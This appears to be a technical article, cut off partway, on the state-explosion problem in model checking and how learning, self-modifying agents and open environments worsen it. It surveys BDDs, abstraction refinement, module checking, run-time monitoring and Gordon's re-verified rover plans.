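# The state-explosion problem in model checking agents that learn, modify themselves and meet changing environments

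## How model checking works and why the number of states explodes

Model checking is an automatic way of deciding whether a system has a given property. An engineer describes the system as a finite model, writes the property in a formal language, and runs a program that searches everything the model can do. The program either confirms that the property holds in all the model's behaviours or finds a behaviour that breaks it. Makers of chips, communication protocols and device drivers use the method routinely. Its main obstacle is state explosion, which means that the number of situations to search grows exponentially with the number of parts in the system. The problem gets worse, and partly changes, when the system is an agent (a program that chooses its own actions) that keeps learning, rewrites its own rules or meets surroundings nobody could list beforehand. Since about 2000 the main response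 has been to do part of the checking while the agent is running.

Model checking dates from the early 1980s. Before that, verifying a program meant proving it correct by hand from axioms and inference rules. Allen Emerson recalled in an interview with Communications of the ACM that it took about 15 pages to prove half a page of program correct. In 1977 Amir Pnueli suggested describing programs that run indefinitely, such as operating systems, in temporal logic, a formal language for properties over time. Emerson and Edmund Clarke in the United States, and independently Queille and Joseph Sifakis in France, then noticed that many such programs have a core with a finite number of states. For example, the part of a program that keeps two processes from using the same printer at once does not depend on what they print. A computer can search all the states of such a core, and in *Automatic Verification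 of Finite-State Concurrent Systems* (1986) Clarke, Emerson and Prasad Sistla argued that nobody needs to construct a proof for these systems.

### The model, the property and the search

A state is a complete description of the modelled system at one moment. The model is a transition system, also called a Kripke structure, with four parts: a finite set $S$ of states, a start state $s_0$, a relation $R$ that lists which state can follow which, and a labelling $L$ that gives the basic facts true in each state. Every state has at least one successor. A trace is the sequence of states that one execution produces, starting at $s_0$ and following $R$ at each step.

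In a small example, two processes share a resource, and a lock lets only one use it at a time. Each process is idle (N), trying to get the resource (T) or using it in its critical section (C). A pair of letters gives the state of the whole system, so TN means that process 1 is trying and process 2 is idle. Only one process moves at a time. An idle process may start trying, a trying process may enter its critical section unless the other process is in its own, and a process in its critical section may go back to idle. Three local states for each of two processes make nine pairs. The lock rules out CC, which leaves eight reachable states with 14 transitions between them.

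In their 2007 Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking*, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis use this problem to illustrate the two properties that matter most here. They write both properties in CTL, a branching-time temporal logic in which A means "in all futures", E "in some future", G "always" and F "at some point".

- $AG\,\neg(C_1 \wedge C_2)$: on all futures, the two processes are never in their critical sections together. This is an invariance property, a requirement that something forbidden never happens.
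- $AG\,(T_1 \rightarrow AF\,C_1)$: whenever process 1 starts trying, it inevitably gets in. This is a response property, a requirement that every trigger is eventually followed by a given response.

To check the invariance property, the program starts at NN and collects successors. The first step gives TN and NT, the second gives CN, TT and NC, and the third gives CT and TC. The fourth gives no new states. CC is not among the eight states reached, so the property holds.

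The checker tests the response property by searching backward. It starts with the states in which process 1 is already in its critical section, CN and CT, and repeatedly adds every state whose successors all lie in the set, until the set stops growing. Here the set never grows, because TN can lead to CN or TT, TT can lead to CT or TC, and TC leads only to TN. The property therefore fails, and the checker can print a counterexample, a trace that violates the property. In the trace NN, TN, TT, TC, TN, TT, TC and so on forever, process 2 repeatedly takes the resource while process 1 waits. Clarke called counterexamples invaluable for debugging, and some engineers use model checkers only to find them. The first implementation could not produce them for "all futures" properties like this one; Michael Browne added that ability to a successor in 1984.

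Suppose the designer adds one bit that records which process asked first, and makes the lock serve requests in that order. TT splits into two states, one for each order, so the model has nine states and still 14 transitions. The backward search adds the TT state where process 1 asked first, then TN, then TC, then the other TT state. Every state in which process 1 is trying is now in the set, so the property holds.

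All this is cheap. Checking a CTL formula takes time

$$O\big(|f| \cdot (|S| + |R|)\big),$$

where $|f|$ is the length of the formula, counted in subformulas, $|S|$ is the number of states, $|R|$ is the number of transitions, and the $O$ hides a constant factor. The algorithm handles the subformulas from the inside out and makes about one pass over the graph for each. The response property above has five subformulas ($T_1$, $C_1$, $AF\,C_1$, the implication, and the whole), and the repaired model has 9 + 14 = 23 states and transitions, so the check takes on the order of 115 elementary steps. The very first algorithm was slower, with a running time that grew with the square of the number of states, and Clarke doubted that it could have handled a thousand of them. The linear-time version verified designs with about 40,000. For LTL, the "linear-time" logic that describes single traces and has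 no A or E, the cost is still linear in the model but exponential in the formula. Since formulas tend to be short and models huge, that is often tolerable.

### Where the states come from

The bound is linear in the size of the graph, but engineers write programs, and the graph that a program describes can be exponentially larger than the program's text.

If a system has $n$ processes with $m$ local states each, a state of the whole system is a combination of one local state from each process, and there are $m \times m \times \dots \times m = m^n$ such combinations. Data has the same effect. An $n$-bit counter can hold $2^n$ values, and each value makes a different state.

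The rules of a system usually exclude some combinations of states, but seldom enough to prevent the explosion. Suppose $n$ processes share a resource through the simple lock, which keeps no record of who asked first. If no process holds the resource, each is either idle or trying, which gives $2^n$ arrangements. If one of the $n$ processes holds it, the others have $2^{n-1}$ arrangements. The total is $2^n + n\,2^{n-1}$ reachable states, or the eight found above for two processes. The last column below assumes a checker that explores a million states per second.

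| Processes | Combinations ($3^n$) | Reachable states | Time to visit them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 8 | 8 microseconds |
| 10 | 59,049 | 6,144 | 6 milliseconds |
| 20 | 3.5 × 10⁹ | 11.5 million | 12 seconds |
| 40 | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹³ | 267 days |
| 60 | 4.2 × 10²⁸ | 3.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1.1 million years |

Every row describes the same few lines of code, run in more copies. Adding a single 32-bit counter that can take any value at any point multiplies the number of states in each row by about 4.3 billion and increases the time for 20 processes from 12 seconds to about 1,600 years. Recording the order of requests adds still more states, because $k$ waiting processes can stand in $k!$ different orders.

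The processes in this example are copies of one another, so for the invariance property a checker only has to track how many are trying and whether one holds the resource. For 40 processes that is 81 cases instead of 23 trillion, though 40 different programs would not allow this reduction. Emerson's part of the Turing lecture describes this use of symmetry, which can shrink a model exponentially.

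### Four ways to avoid visiting every state

Clarke's part of the lecture singles out four breakthroughs against state explosion. Each works by exploiting some structure that real designs tend to have.

Binary decision diagrams exploit regularity. Each diagram represents a yes-or-no function by testing its variables in a fixed order and merging equivalent branches. In 1987 Ken McMillan, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, realised that a checker could store whole sets of states this way and compute the successors of a set in one operation, without listing its members. The set "at most one process is in its critical section" has trillions of members for 40 processes, yet its diagram needs only a handful of nodes per process. The technique soon handled examples with more than 10²⁰ states, and refinements in the 1990s raised the record above 10¹²⁰. That historical record never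 meant that checkers could handle every system of that size. Chan, Anderson and colleagues explain in *Improving Efficiency of Symbolic Model Checking for State-Based System Requirements* that the limit moved from the number of states to the size of the diagrams, which depends on how the system is built. The method fails for some functions, such as the middle output bit of a circuit that multiplies two $n$-bit numbers, because the diagram is exponentially large whatever the variable order.

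Partial-order reduction avoids exploring every order of independent events. Two events are independent if executing them in either order leads to the same state. The method suits software, where processes mostly run without a common clock. In the lock example, process 1 starting to try and process 2 starting to try are independent because NN leads to TT through either TN or NT, and the order doesn't matter for a property that mentions only the critical sections. Ten independent events can happen in 3,628,800 orders that pass through 1,024 different states. If the order doesn't affect whether the property holds, the checker can follow just one order and visit 11 states. Valmari, Godefroid and Peled each worked out rules for choosing which events to explore at each state, and Holzmann's model checker SPIN uses Peled's.

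Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement relies on the fact that most details of a design are irrelevant to any one property. An abstraction groups many states of the real model into one abstract state and allows a step between two abstract states whenever some real state in the first can step to some real state in the second. Every real trace then has a counterpart in the abstract model, so a property that holds on all abstract traces holds on all real ones. The check is therefore sound, meaning that it approves only systems that satisfy the property, but it is not yet complete, because it can also reject a correct system. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, give the example of a traffic light that cycles through red, green and yellow. Merging green and yellow into a single state, "go", lets the abstract light stay on "go" forever, which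 violates the property that the light always turns red again. The real light cannot do that, so the counterexample is spurious.

Their method then automatically replays the abstract counterexample on the real model. If the replay succeeds, the error is genuine. If it fails, the checker finds the step where it failed, splits the abstract state responsible, and starts again. Finding the coarsest split that works is NP-hard (no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases), so they use one that is quick to find but may not be the coarsest. On a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches, or one-bit memory cells, two other versions of the same family of model checkers had failed. The new method abstracted 144 variables, refined the abstraction three times and found a subtle error. Microsoft's SLAM project used the same loop to check Windows device drivers, and researchers have since applied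 it to language-model agents.

Bounded model checking exploits the fact that many errors show up after few steps. It asks whether a bad state $B$ is reachable within $k$ steps and writes the question as one large logical formula:

$$I(s_0) \wedge R(s_0,s_1) \wedge \dots \wedge R(s_{k-1},s_k) \wedge \big(B(s_0) \vee \dots \vee B(s_k)\big).$$

Here $I$ picks out the start states and $R$ the allowed steps. A SAT solver then searches for true-or-false values that satisfy the formula, and any solution is a counterexample. A state needs only about $\log_2 |S|$ true-or-false variables, so even a design with $10^{10{,}000}$ states needs only about 33,000 variables per step, and Clarke's group found errors in designs of that size. For one circuit with 9,510 latches, the formula had 4 million variables, and the solver found the shortest counterexample, 37 steps long, in 69 seconds.

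If bounded checking finds no counterexample of length $k$, there may still be a longer one, so the result does not prove that the property holds. For an invariance property, the search becomes conclusive once $k$ reaches the greatest distance from the start to any reachable state. That distance is three in the eight-state lock. It is hard to compute for a large circuit, and researchers have developed other ways to complete the proof, including induction.

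All four techniques take the transition relation $R$ as given before the search starts. If one rule of the system changes, the decision diagram for $R$ describes the wrong system, events that used to be independent may interfere, the abstraction may leave out a real trace, and the solver's "no solution" result applies to the old formula. This hardly matters for a chip, since engineers finalize the design before they manufacture it.

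### Why no technique works every time

Complexity theory explains why the remedies always depend on some helpful structure. *Complexity Results for Model Checking* covers what it calls compact systems, such as concurrent programs, whose descriptions can be exponentially smaller than their state graphs. Standard algorithms would need exponential space for these systems. More efficient ones need only polynomial space, but they may still take exponential time. For bounded Petri nets, a common notation for concurrent systems, checking either CTL or LTL is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input.

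Any computation that uses a limited amount of memory can be turned into a check of an invariance property. The contents of the memory at one moment are a state, the computer's instructions give the transitions, and the property to check is "the machine never outputs yes". The model's description is short because it contains only the instructions and a list of memory cells. A model checker that was fast on every short description would therefore solve every PSPACE problem fast. Almost no complexity theorist believes that is possible, though nobody has ruled it out. Clarke therefore called state explosion unavoidable in the worst case, assuming that P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, differs from PSPACE.

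Better data structures do not avoid this problem either. *The size of BDDs and other data structures* proves that no representation can, for all models and formulas, store the set of start states satisfying a formula in polynomial size and also allow a state to be looked up in polynomial time. The blow-up is therefore not limited to decision diagrams.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* announced refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, the version of SAT with three variables per clause, takes time at least $2^{cn}$ on $n$ variables for some fixed $c > 0$. Bounded model checking relies on SAT solvers, so the result removes a supposed limit on how fast it could become on very large formulas. It does not speed up any check that engineers run today.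 Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, and the formula for the circuit above had 4 million variables. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, an established practical method for solving SAT.

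The PSPACE results still hold, because they come from translating memory-limited computations into models, as above, and that translation does not depend on how long 3-SAT takes. The new algorithm's speedup does not extend even to all of NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, which lies inside PSPACE. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the algorithm gives no new result for the travelling salesman problem, because rewriting that problem as 3-SAT adds too many variables.

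Besides size, Sifakis named one other limit in the interview with Communications of the ACM, the difficulty of building a faithful model. This is fairly easy for hardware and harder for software, and he said nobody knew how to do it for software together with the machine it runs on. A model checker's verdict applies to the model, so it holds for the real system only as far as the model is accurate.

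Run-time verification checks a running system's trace against a formal property. A component called a monitor reads the trace as the system produces it and gives a verdict. This requires no state graph, so the computation needed does not depend on $m^n$, but the verdict covers only the execution that took place.

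## What learning, self-modification and an open environment add to the problem

In the lock example, the rules stay the same throughout, but an agent that learns or rewrites itself changes its own transition relation $R$ while it is running. Model checking can handle this in principle by including the current rules, $\theta$, in the state, which becomes a pair $(s,\theta)$. An ordinary step changes $s$ and leaves $\theta$ alone, while a learning step or a rewrite replaces $\theta$ with some $\theta'$. The transition relation between pairs never changes, so a checker can search the pairs just as it searched the states of the lock.

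This search can fail in three ways, and people often call all three "state explosion". The number of pairs may be finite but too large to search in a practical amount of time. There may be infinitely many pairs, in which case the search may never finish, and for some classes of system the question is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. Or nobody may know which rules the agent could adopt or what its environment could do, so there is no model to search. A faster computer helps only with the first problem.

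Learning mostly makes the state space larger. Self-modification does the same if the agent chooses from a fixed list of changes, but it makes the model-checking problem undecidable if the agent may write any program. The main difficulty with an open environment is that the designer cannot know every event or participant the model should include, though allowing any number of other agents also makes the problem undecidable.

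### A learned plan is part of the state

Gordon (2011), in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, represents an agent's plan as a table with a row for each state of the plan and a column for each joint action, meaning one combination of what all the agents do in a single time step. Each entry gives the agent's next state, or 0 if there is none. In Gordon's running example, two planetary rovers have two actions each and a lander has three, so the table has 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 columns.

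Suppose a plan has 25 states and 12 columns. The table has 300 entries, and each can take 26 values (25 next states or 0), so the number of possible plans is

$$26^{300} \approx 3 \times 10^{424}.$$

Three agents whose plans stay fixed have $25^3 = 15{,}625$ joint states, and a checker exploring a million states per second visits them all in about a sixtieth of a second. If one of the three can change its plan arbitrarily, the state must include that plan, and the count rises to about $5 \times 10^{428}$. If all three can, it is about $5 \times 10^{1277}$. For comparison, one of the largest systems that researchers checked with decision diagrams in the 1990s had $10^{120}$ states.

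Most of these plans would never arise, because a learner starts from one plan and changes it by some rule. If each learning step alters a single entry, one step can reach 300 × 25 = 7,500 other plans, and ten steps can reach at most about $10^{32}$. If the rule can only delete entries, replacing a next state with 0, then at most $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, plans are reachable however long the agent learns.

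There are still far too many plans to search, about $10^{90}$, but invariance properties don't require a search. Deleting an entry removes traces and adds none, so if something forbidden never happened before the deletion, it never happens afterward. This argument about the learning rule covers all the plans. In Gordon's example, the lander's transmitter breaks and the lander drops the action "transmit" from its plan, which doesn't need to be checked again.

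This kind of argument requires knowing the learning rule. Without it, the checker has to allow any entry to change to any value. Almost any property worth checking is bound to fail for some of the $26^{300}$ possible tables, so the checker would answer "no" and the designer would learn nothing about the agent's actual future.

Even when the learning rule is known, what the agent learns usually depends on what it observes. Two copies of the same agent working in different environments end up with different plans, so working out which plans are reachable requires a model of those environments. Uncertainty about the environments therefore leads to uncertainty about which plans the agent can reach.

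An agent can have infinitely many possible plans only if its memory can grow. A table with 300 entries has finitely many possible contents, and so does a neural network with a million 32-bit weights, although it has $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings. An agent that can keep adding rows to its table, or rules to a list, has infinitely many possible plans.

### Rules that replace other rules

Self-modifying code is a case where the list of possible changes is known. Malware writers use such code to mislead virus scanners. *LTL Model Checking of Self Modifying Code* (Touili and Ye, 2019) gives a small example in which one instruction overwrites a byte of an earlier instruction and turns "push a value on the stack" into "jump to an address". At that address the program calls a system function that copies files. Anyone who analyzes the code as it stands before the program starts will wrongly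 conclude that the program can never make this call.

*Reachability Analysis of Self Modifying Code* (Touili and Ye, 2019) models self-modifying programs by extending a standard model, the pushdown system. A pushdown system has a finite set of control points, which correspond to places in the program, and a stack, a last-in-first-out list that can record which procedure called which. The stack can grow without limit, so the system has infinitely many states. Reachability is still decidable because a small finite automaton can describe an infinite set of stacks (for instance, all stacks that hold only the symbol $\gamma$), and the checking algorithm adds transitions to the automaton until there are none left to add.

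A self-modifying pushdown system has two sorts of rule:

$$\langle p,\gamma\rangle \hookrightarrow \langle p',w\rangle \qquad \text{and} \qquad p \xrightarrow{(r_1,\,r_2)} p'.$$

An ordinary rule, on the left, applies at control point $p$ when $\gamma$ is on top of the stack. It moves to $p'$ and replaces $\gamma$ with the string $w$. A modifying rule, on the right, moves from $p$ to $p'$, deletes rule $r_1$ from the rules in force and adds rule $r_2$. Touili and Ye call the set of rules in force the phase, which is the $\theta$ in the pairs above.

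In one of their examples, a system runs from $p_1$ through $p_2$ to $p_3$, where a modifying rule replaces $r_1$ with $r_3$ and moves the system to $p_4$. None of the original rules starts at $p_4$, but $r_3$ does, so the system continues to $p_2$ and $p_3$ again. It stops there because the modifying rule has to delete $r_1$, which is already gone.

Since the number of phases is finite, one can translate the system into an ordinary pushdown system by making every combination of control point and phase a control point of its own. With $|\Delta|$ ordinary and $|\Delta_c|$ modifying rules, any subset of the rules might be a phase, so the number of control points grows from $|P|$ to

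$$|P| \cdot 2^{O(|\Delta| + |\Delta_c|)}.$$

The largest randomly generated system in Touili and Ye's backward-search tests had 5,050 ordinary rules and 8 modifying ones, which together have $2^{5058}$ subsets. Only rules named in a modification can enter or leave the active set, and eight modifications name at most 16 rules, so at most $2^{16}$ = 65,536 of these subsets, or phases, can occur. Even so, translating the system and searching the result took 94,031 seconds, about 26 hours. A more compact symbolic translation took 205 seconds to build, but the standard tool then failed on it because the relations between phases were too large.

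Touili and Ye's own algorithm searches the self-modifying system directly and took 23 seconds. It stores the phase alongside the control point in the automaton, and in forward search it adds a phase only when some rule leads to it. The worst case is still exponential, because a program that can swap $k$ pairs of rules back and forth independently can reach $2^k$ phases. Malware seldom seems to reach this worst case. Touili and Ye later used the same direct approach to check LTL properties, applied their tool to 892 self-modifying malware samples, and detected several that well-known virus scanners had missed.

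So self-modification doesn't by itself put an agent beyond model checking, but every rule $r_1$ and $r_2$ has to be listed before the search starts. This is possible for malware because an analyst can extract the rules from the binary file, but an agent's designer doesn't yet have the code that the agent will write later.

### When the agent may write any program

If an agent may replace its code with any program, no checker can give the correct answer about it in every case. The proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved undecidable in 1936. For any program, we can build a system that only runs that program one step at a time, and mark the state in which the program has stopped. The invariance property "the system never enters the marked state" then holds exactly when the program runs forever. A checker that could decide this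 property correctly for every program would therefore solve the halting problem.

*Computationally Feasible Strategies* (2023) uses this construction for an agent whose only action is "idle", so the agent's choices add nothing to the difficulty. Rice's theorem, a standard result of computability theory, shows more generally that every non-trivial property of the function a program computes is undecidable.

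A program with unlimited memory can store instructions as data and carry them out without changing its own code, and Touili and Ye cite a proof by Bonfante and colleagues that self-modifying programs can be turned into equivalent non-modifying ones. Self-modification is therefore not really the cause here, but it does change who chooses the program. A careful designer can stay within a class that is easy to check, such as programs whose loops all have fixed bounds, but an agent that writes its own replacement may leave that class without anyone deciding that it should.

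The theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every program, but it allows one that proves many programs correct and answers "don't know" for the rest. It also doesn't strictly apply to physical computers, because their memory is finite. That makes the question decidable in principle, but one gigabyte of memory has about $2^{8{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible contents, far too many to check one by one.

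### An environment that makes its own choices

Kupferman and Vardi, in *Module Checking*, explain openness with two drinks machines. Both boil water and serve tea or coffee, but the first makes the choice itself and the second lets the customer choose. The two machines have the same state graph. The CTL formula $AG\,EF\,tea$ means that it is always possible for the machine to serve tea eventually. This property holds for the first machine but not for the second, because every customer might want coffee. An ordinary model checker does not distinguish between the machines and reports that the property holds for both.

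Module checking correctly handles an open environment. It divides the states into system states, where the system chooses the next step, and environment states, where the environment chooses. It then unfolds the graph into an infinite tree of all possible futures. The environment can remove branches only at environment states, and it must leave at least one branch at each. The property must hold in every tree that can result. If each customer likes tea, coffee or both, a queue of ten people already gives $3^{10}$ = 59,049 different environments, and an endless queue gives infinitely many.

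An algorithm can still solve the problem. It builds one automaton that accepts all the cut-down trees and another that accepts all the trees violating the property, then tests whether both accept any of the same trees. The journal version of *Module checking* (Kupferman, Vardi and Wolper, 2001) gives the exact complexity for finite systems. *Module checking of pushdown multi-agent systems* (2020) reports the corresponding results for systems with a stack. In the table, CTL* is a logic that contains both CTL and LTL. EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in time exponential in a polynomial of the input size, and 2EXPTIME and 3EXPTIME add one and two further levels of exponent.

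| Logic and model | Model checking (closed) | Module checking (open) |
|---|---|---|
| LTL, finite | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| CTL, finite | linear time | EXPTIME-complete |
| CTL*, finite | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| CTL, with a stack | EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| CTL*, with a stack | 2EXPTIME-complete | 3EXPTIME-complete |

The increase in complexity for CTL is large. EXPTIME-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, whereas the PSPACE results for concurrent programs rule one out only under the unproved assumption that P ≠ PSPACE.

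For most engineering purposes, module checking is easier than the table suggests. The exponential growth is in the length of the formula, so for a finite system and a fixed CTL or CTL* formula, the time is polynomial in the size of the model. If a formula quantifies only over all futures, module checking and model checking give the same answer and have the same complexity, because cutting branches removes traces but never adds any. Invariance and response properties both have this form. Even "it is always possible to serve tea", which includes a "some future", takes only linear time. The high complexity arises for formulas that combine what must happen and what could happen in more elaborate ways.

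An environment of this sort therefore adds to the state explosion mainly through its own variables. Twenty yes-or-no conditions in the environment can multiply the number of states by about a million. Module checking also assumes that the designer has listed the environment's possible moves. For example, the model of the drinks machine has a state in which customers choose tea or coffee, but none in which somebody unplugs the machine.

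### Any number of agents

Openness may also mean that agents come and go, so their number isn't known in advance. The model is finite for any fixed number $n$ of agents, but whether a property holds for every $n$ is a question about infinitely many models. Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved this question undecidable in general in "Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems" (1986).

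*Counter Attack on Byzantine Generals* (2012) outlines a proof of this kind for fault-tolerant distributed algorithms. It uses two-counter machines, which are programs that store two whole numbers and can only add one, subtract one and test for zero. These machines can simulate any computer program, so their halting problem is also undecidable. One process in the system acts as the controller and runs the machine's program. Each of the other processes holds at most one mark for one of the counters, and a counter's value is the number of processes marked for it. Each step of the machine adds at most one mark, so a system with $n$ storage processes can simulate $n$ steps. The controller therefore reaches "halt" in a system of some size if and only if the machine halts.

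Each system in this construction is finite, so a checker can handle it. Checking $n = 1, 2, 3$ and so on would eventually find an error if some size had one, but would never end if none did.

*Safety Analysis of Parameterized Networks with Shared Counters* (2026) proves that reachability stays undecidable even without a controller process, when all processes follow the same protocol and share counters. The construction needs extra counters and a preparatory phase to keep the processes consistent with the single run they simulate.

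As with state explosion, the way around the general result is to find helpful structure, and the simple lock has plenty. If two of a thousand processes could be in their critical sections together, they could also get there without the other 998, because the lock blocks entry only when another process is inside, so removing processes never blocks a step. Checking two processes therefore settles the invariance property for any number, which makes two the cutoff for this system. In *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013) defined a class of multi-agent systems for which they could establish cutoffs, and built the technique into the model checker MCMAS. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives a method for invariance-type properties that puts no bound on the number of agents and can represent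 agents joining and leaving.

In both cases every agent has to be an instance of a known template, so the methods can handle many more such agents but not one whose program the designer has never seen.

### Events that nobody listed

Costantini (2024) argues in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents* that checks before release are not enough for agents that learn or for systems that strangers can join, because nobody can fully predict which events such an agent will perceive. New events may lead it to adopt objectives and plans that the original check did not cover.

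Gordon gives an example from 1991 in which people did the adapting. During a power shortage in New York, AT&T tried to help by bringing in its own generators. By Gordon's account, this caused a local overload, AT&T lost power, and its regional telephone network broke down. The failure spread to the national network and then to others, including air traffic control. Even a perfectly accurate model of the telephone network could have had no state in which aircraft were grounded.

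A designer who doesn't know how the environment will behave can let it do anything at any moment, though this makes the model larger. A check against such an environment is sound for any behavior the model can express, but few useful properties pass it. For example, if the environment may block every message forever, no response property that depends on a message arriving can hold. A useful guarantee therefore requires an assumption about the environment, and it holds only while that assumption is true.

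### Checking every foreseen variant together

Before release, the best available approach is to list all the ways the agent and its surroundings might change, and check them all in one model. The technique comes from software product lines, which are families of similar programs that differ in their features. Classen, Heymans and colleagues point out in *Symbolic Model Checking of Software Product Lines* that $n$ features can give $2^n$ programs, each with its own state explosion. Their remedy is the featured transition system, a single graph in which each transition carries a condition such as "only with encryption". The checker works on this graph and returns the programs that satisfy the property, so it need not recheck shared behaviour for each program.

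Each program in a product line has a fixed set of features. *Model checking adaptive software with featured transition systems* (Cordy, Classen and colleagues, 2013) lets features switch on and off while the system runs, and also uses features to describe the environment, including failures and attacks. The paper defines a macrostate $(s, c, e)$ as the system's state, its current configuration and the environment's current configuration. The configuration $c$ plays the same role as the phase in a self-modifying pushdown system.

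One example is a router that receives a message, routes it and sends it on. It can turn encryption on or off, and the network around it may be safe or unsafe. Six states, two configurations and two environments make 24 combinations. If the router is ready, with encryption off and the network safe, receiving a message can lead to any of four macrostates, because the encryption setting and the network's safety may each have changed. Once it has routed a message, the router cannot reconfigure until it is ready for the next one. In an unsafe network, the router must encrypt every packet before sending it.

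To check this, Cordy and colleagues treat the system and its environment as players in a game. The requirement holds if the router has a strategy for reconfiguring itself that meets the requirement whatever the environment does. The router can do this by turning encryption on whenever a message arrives, before routing it. Requirements can also depend on features. For example, a satellite must always maintain its altitude, but has to keep making observations only while its solar panels are undamaged. Cordy and colleagues call a system resilient if it can meet all its requirements from at least one starting configuration.

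This is an advance on checking one fixed design, since it proves in advance that the system can adapt correctly to every combination on the list. But each feature added to the list can double the number of states. Writing the learned plan of 300 entries as features would take five yes-or-no features per entry, 1,500 in all, and the checker would again have to deal with the $10^{424}$ plans.

The framework also assumes that the software can detect every environment feature and reconfigure instantly. Cordy and colleagues note that the router would have to wait before sending if it first had to download its encryption code.

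More fundamentally, somebody has to list the features. The unexpected environmental changes that Cordy and colleagues describe are changes to listed features, and only their timing is unexpected. A kind of failure that nobody listed as a feature occurs in none of the macrostates, so the proof does not apply to it.

### What it means to leave verification until run time

Anything a design-time model cannot cover has to be dealt with while the agent is running. People use "run-time" for three different activities, which help with different difficulties.

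Re-verification means checking the model again after the agent or its environment has changed. Gordon's agents do this after learning. It keeps the search small because the checker searches only the agent's current plan. With three agents, that means 15,625 joint states, times a small factor for the property, instead of $5 \times 10^{428}$. The result applies only to the current plan, so the agent needs a new check after each change, preferably before acting on the change. Re-verification also still needs a model, and it does not reveal anything in the environment that the model leaves out.

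Monitoring the trace needs no model of the agent or its surroundings, so it can catch a violation caused by an event nobody foresaw, as long as the violation itself appears in the trace. Costantini proposes that agents monitor themselves in this way, checking only what the designer considers important and taking countermeasures when something goes wrong. In the lock example, a simple monitor would report a violation only once both processes were in their critical sections, when the harm might already be done. It could never report a violation of "every process that tries eventually gets in", because a process that is still waiting may get in later.

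Enforcement means proving a limit before release and then holding the agent to it while it runs. The lock does this by blocking entry whenever the resource is in use, whatever the two processes have learned and however they have rewritten themselves. The proof that they never use the resource together therefore depends on the lock's rules, not theirs. This proof stays small because it leaves out most of the agent, but it holds only if the processes cannot reach the resource another way or rewrite the lock. It also covers only the property that the lock enforces, not the response property, which the simple lock fails. Restricting an agent to learning steps already proved safe, such as Gordon's deletions, is another form of enforcement.

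## Re-checking an agent's plan after every learned change

Designers edit a system many times before they finish it, and a full model check after each edit repeats most of the work of the previous check. Sokolsky and Smolka (1994), in *Incremental Model Checking in the Modal Mu-Calculus*, presented what they believed was the first algorithm to reuse that work. It keeps a record of which parts of the property hold in which states. When the designer adds or deletes a transition, the algorithm corrects the record at that point, then updates the entries that depend on the correction until nothing more changes. They tested it on a scheduler built as a ring of identical processes. With ten processes, the first check took 18.90 seconds. They then removed the transition that starts the ring, which deadlocks the scheduler, and the re-check found the deadlock in 0.01 seconds.

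The saving depends on where the change falls. When Sokolsky and Smolka added one transition to a long chain, the corrections spread along the whole chain and back, and the re-check took about 75% longer than the first check. They also proved that no algorithm of this kind, which keeps no global information between edits, can have a running time bounded by the size of the edit alone. A single new transition may connect the start state to thousands of previously unreachable states.

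In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research, 2000), Diana Gordon of the US Naval Research Laboratory applied the idea to agents that edit their own plans while they work. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's law that a robot may not harm a human. That law is too vague to check, so Gordon replaced it with specific properties such as "Never delete a user's file". An Asimovian agent is one that can check reasonably quickly whether such properties still hold after it has learned something.

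### The cycle of learning and checking

Each state of a plan allows the agent only some of its actions. A designer can write the initial plans, or an evolutionary algorithm can breed them in a simulator by altering plans at random and keeping those that score best. Before release, a model checker tests the plans and the designer repairs any that fail.

Once at work, the agent may meet conditions that its plan handles badly. It then alters the plan in one place, and the model checker runs again. If the properties still hold, the agent carries on with the new plan. If they don't, the agent can undo the change and try another, or keep the change and repair the plan somewhere else, perhaps guided by the counterexample. Gordon leaves methods of repair to later work, so the paper supplies only a way to accept or reject each change.

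Gordon also doesn't specify how an agent picks among its allowed actions. The agent might use its sensors, for example. The check covers every choice the agent could make, so the result doesn't depend on how it chooses.

A team can share one joint plan, or each agent can have its own plan and learn separately. Agents with separate plans take turns learning. After each change, they send their plans to the agent with the most computing power, which combines them into a joint plan and checks it.

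### Two rovers and a lander

In the running example, a far rover F collects samples, an intermediary rover I carries them, and a lander L takes them in and transmits data to Earth. F is either COLLECTING or DELIVERING, and I is either RECEIVING or DELIVERING. The lander's plan has three states:

| L's state | Actions L may take | Next state if I receives | Next state if I delivers |
|---|---|---|---|
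| TRANSMITTING | transmit or pause | RECEIVING after transmit, PAUSING after pause | TRANSMITTING |
| PAUSING | pause | RECEIVING | TRANSMITTING |
| RECEIVING | receive | TRANSMITTING | RECEIVING |

The team has to satisfy two properties, in which □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually":

$$P_1:\ \Box\,\neg(\text{I-deliver} \wedge \text{L-transmit}) \qquad\qquad P_2:\ \Box\,(\text{F-deliver} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{L-receive})$$

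P1 is an invariance property that forbids L to take in new data from I while transmitting older data to Earth. P2 is a response property that requires L to receive at some point after every delivery by F.

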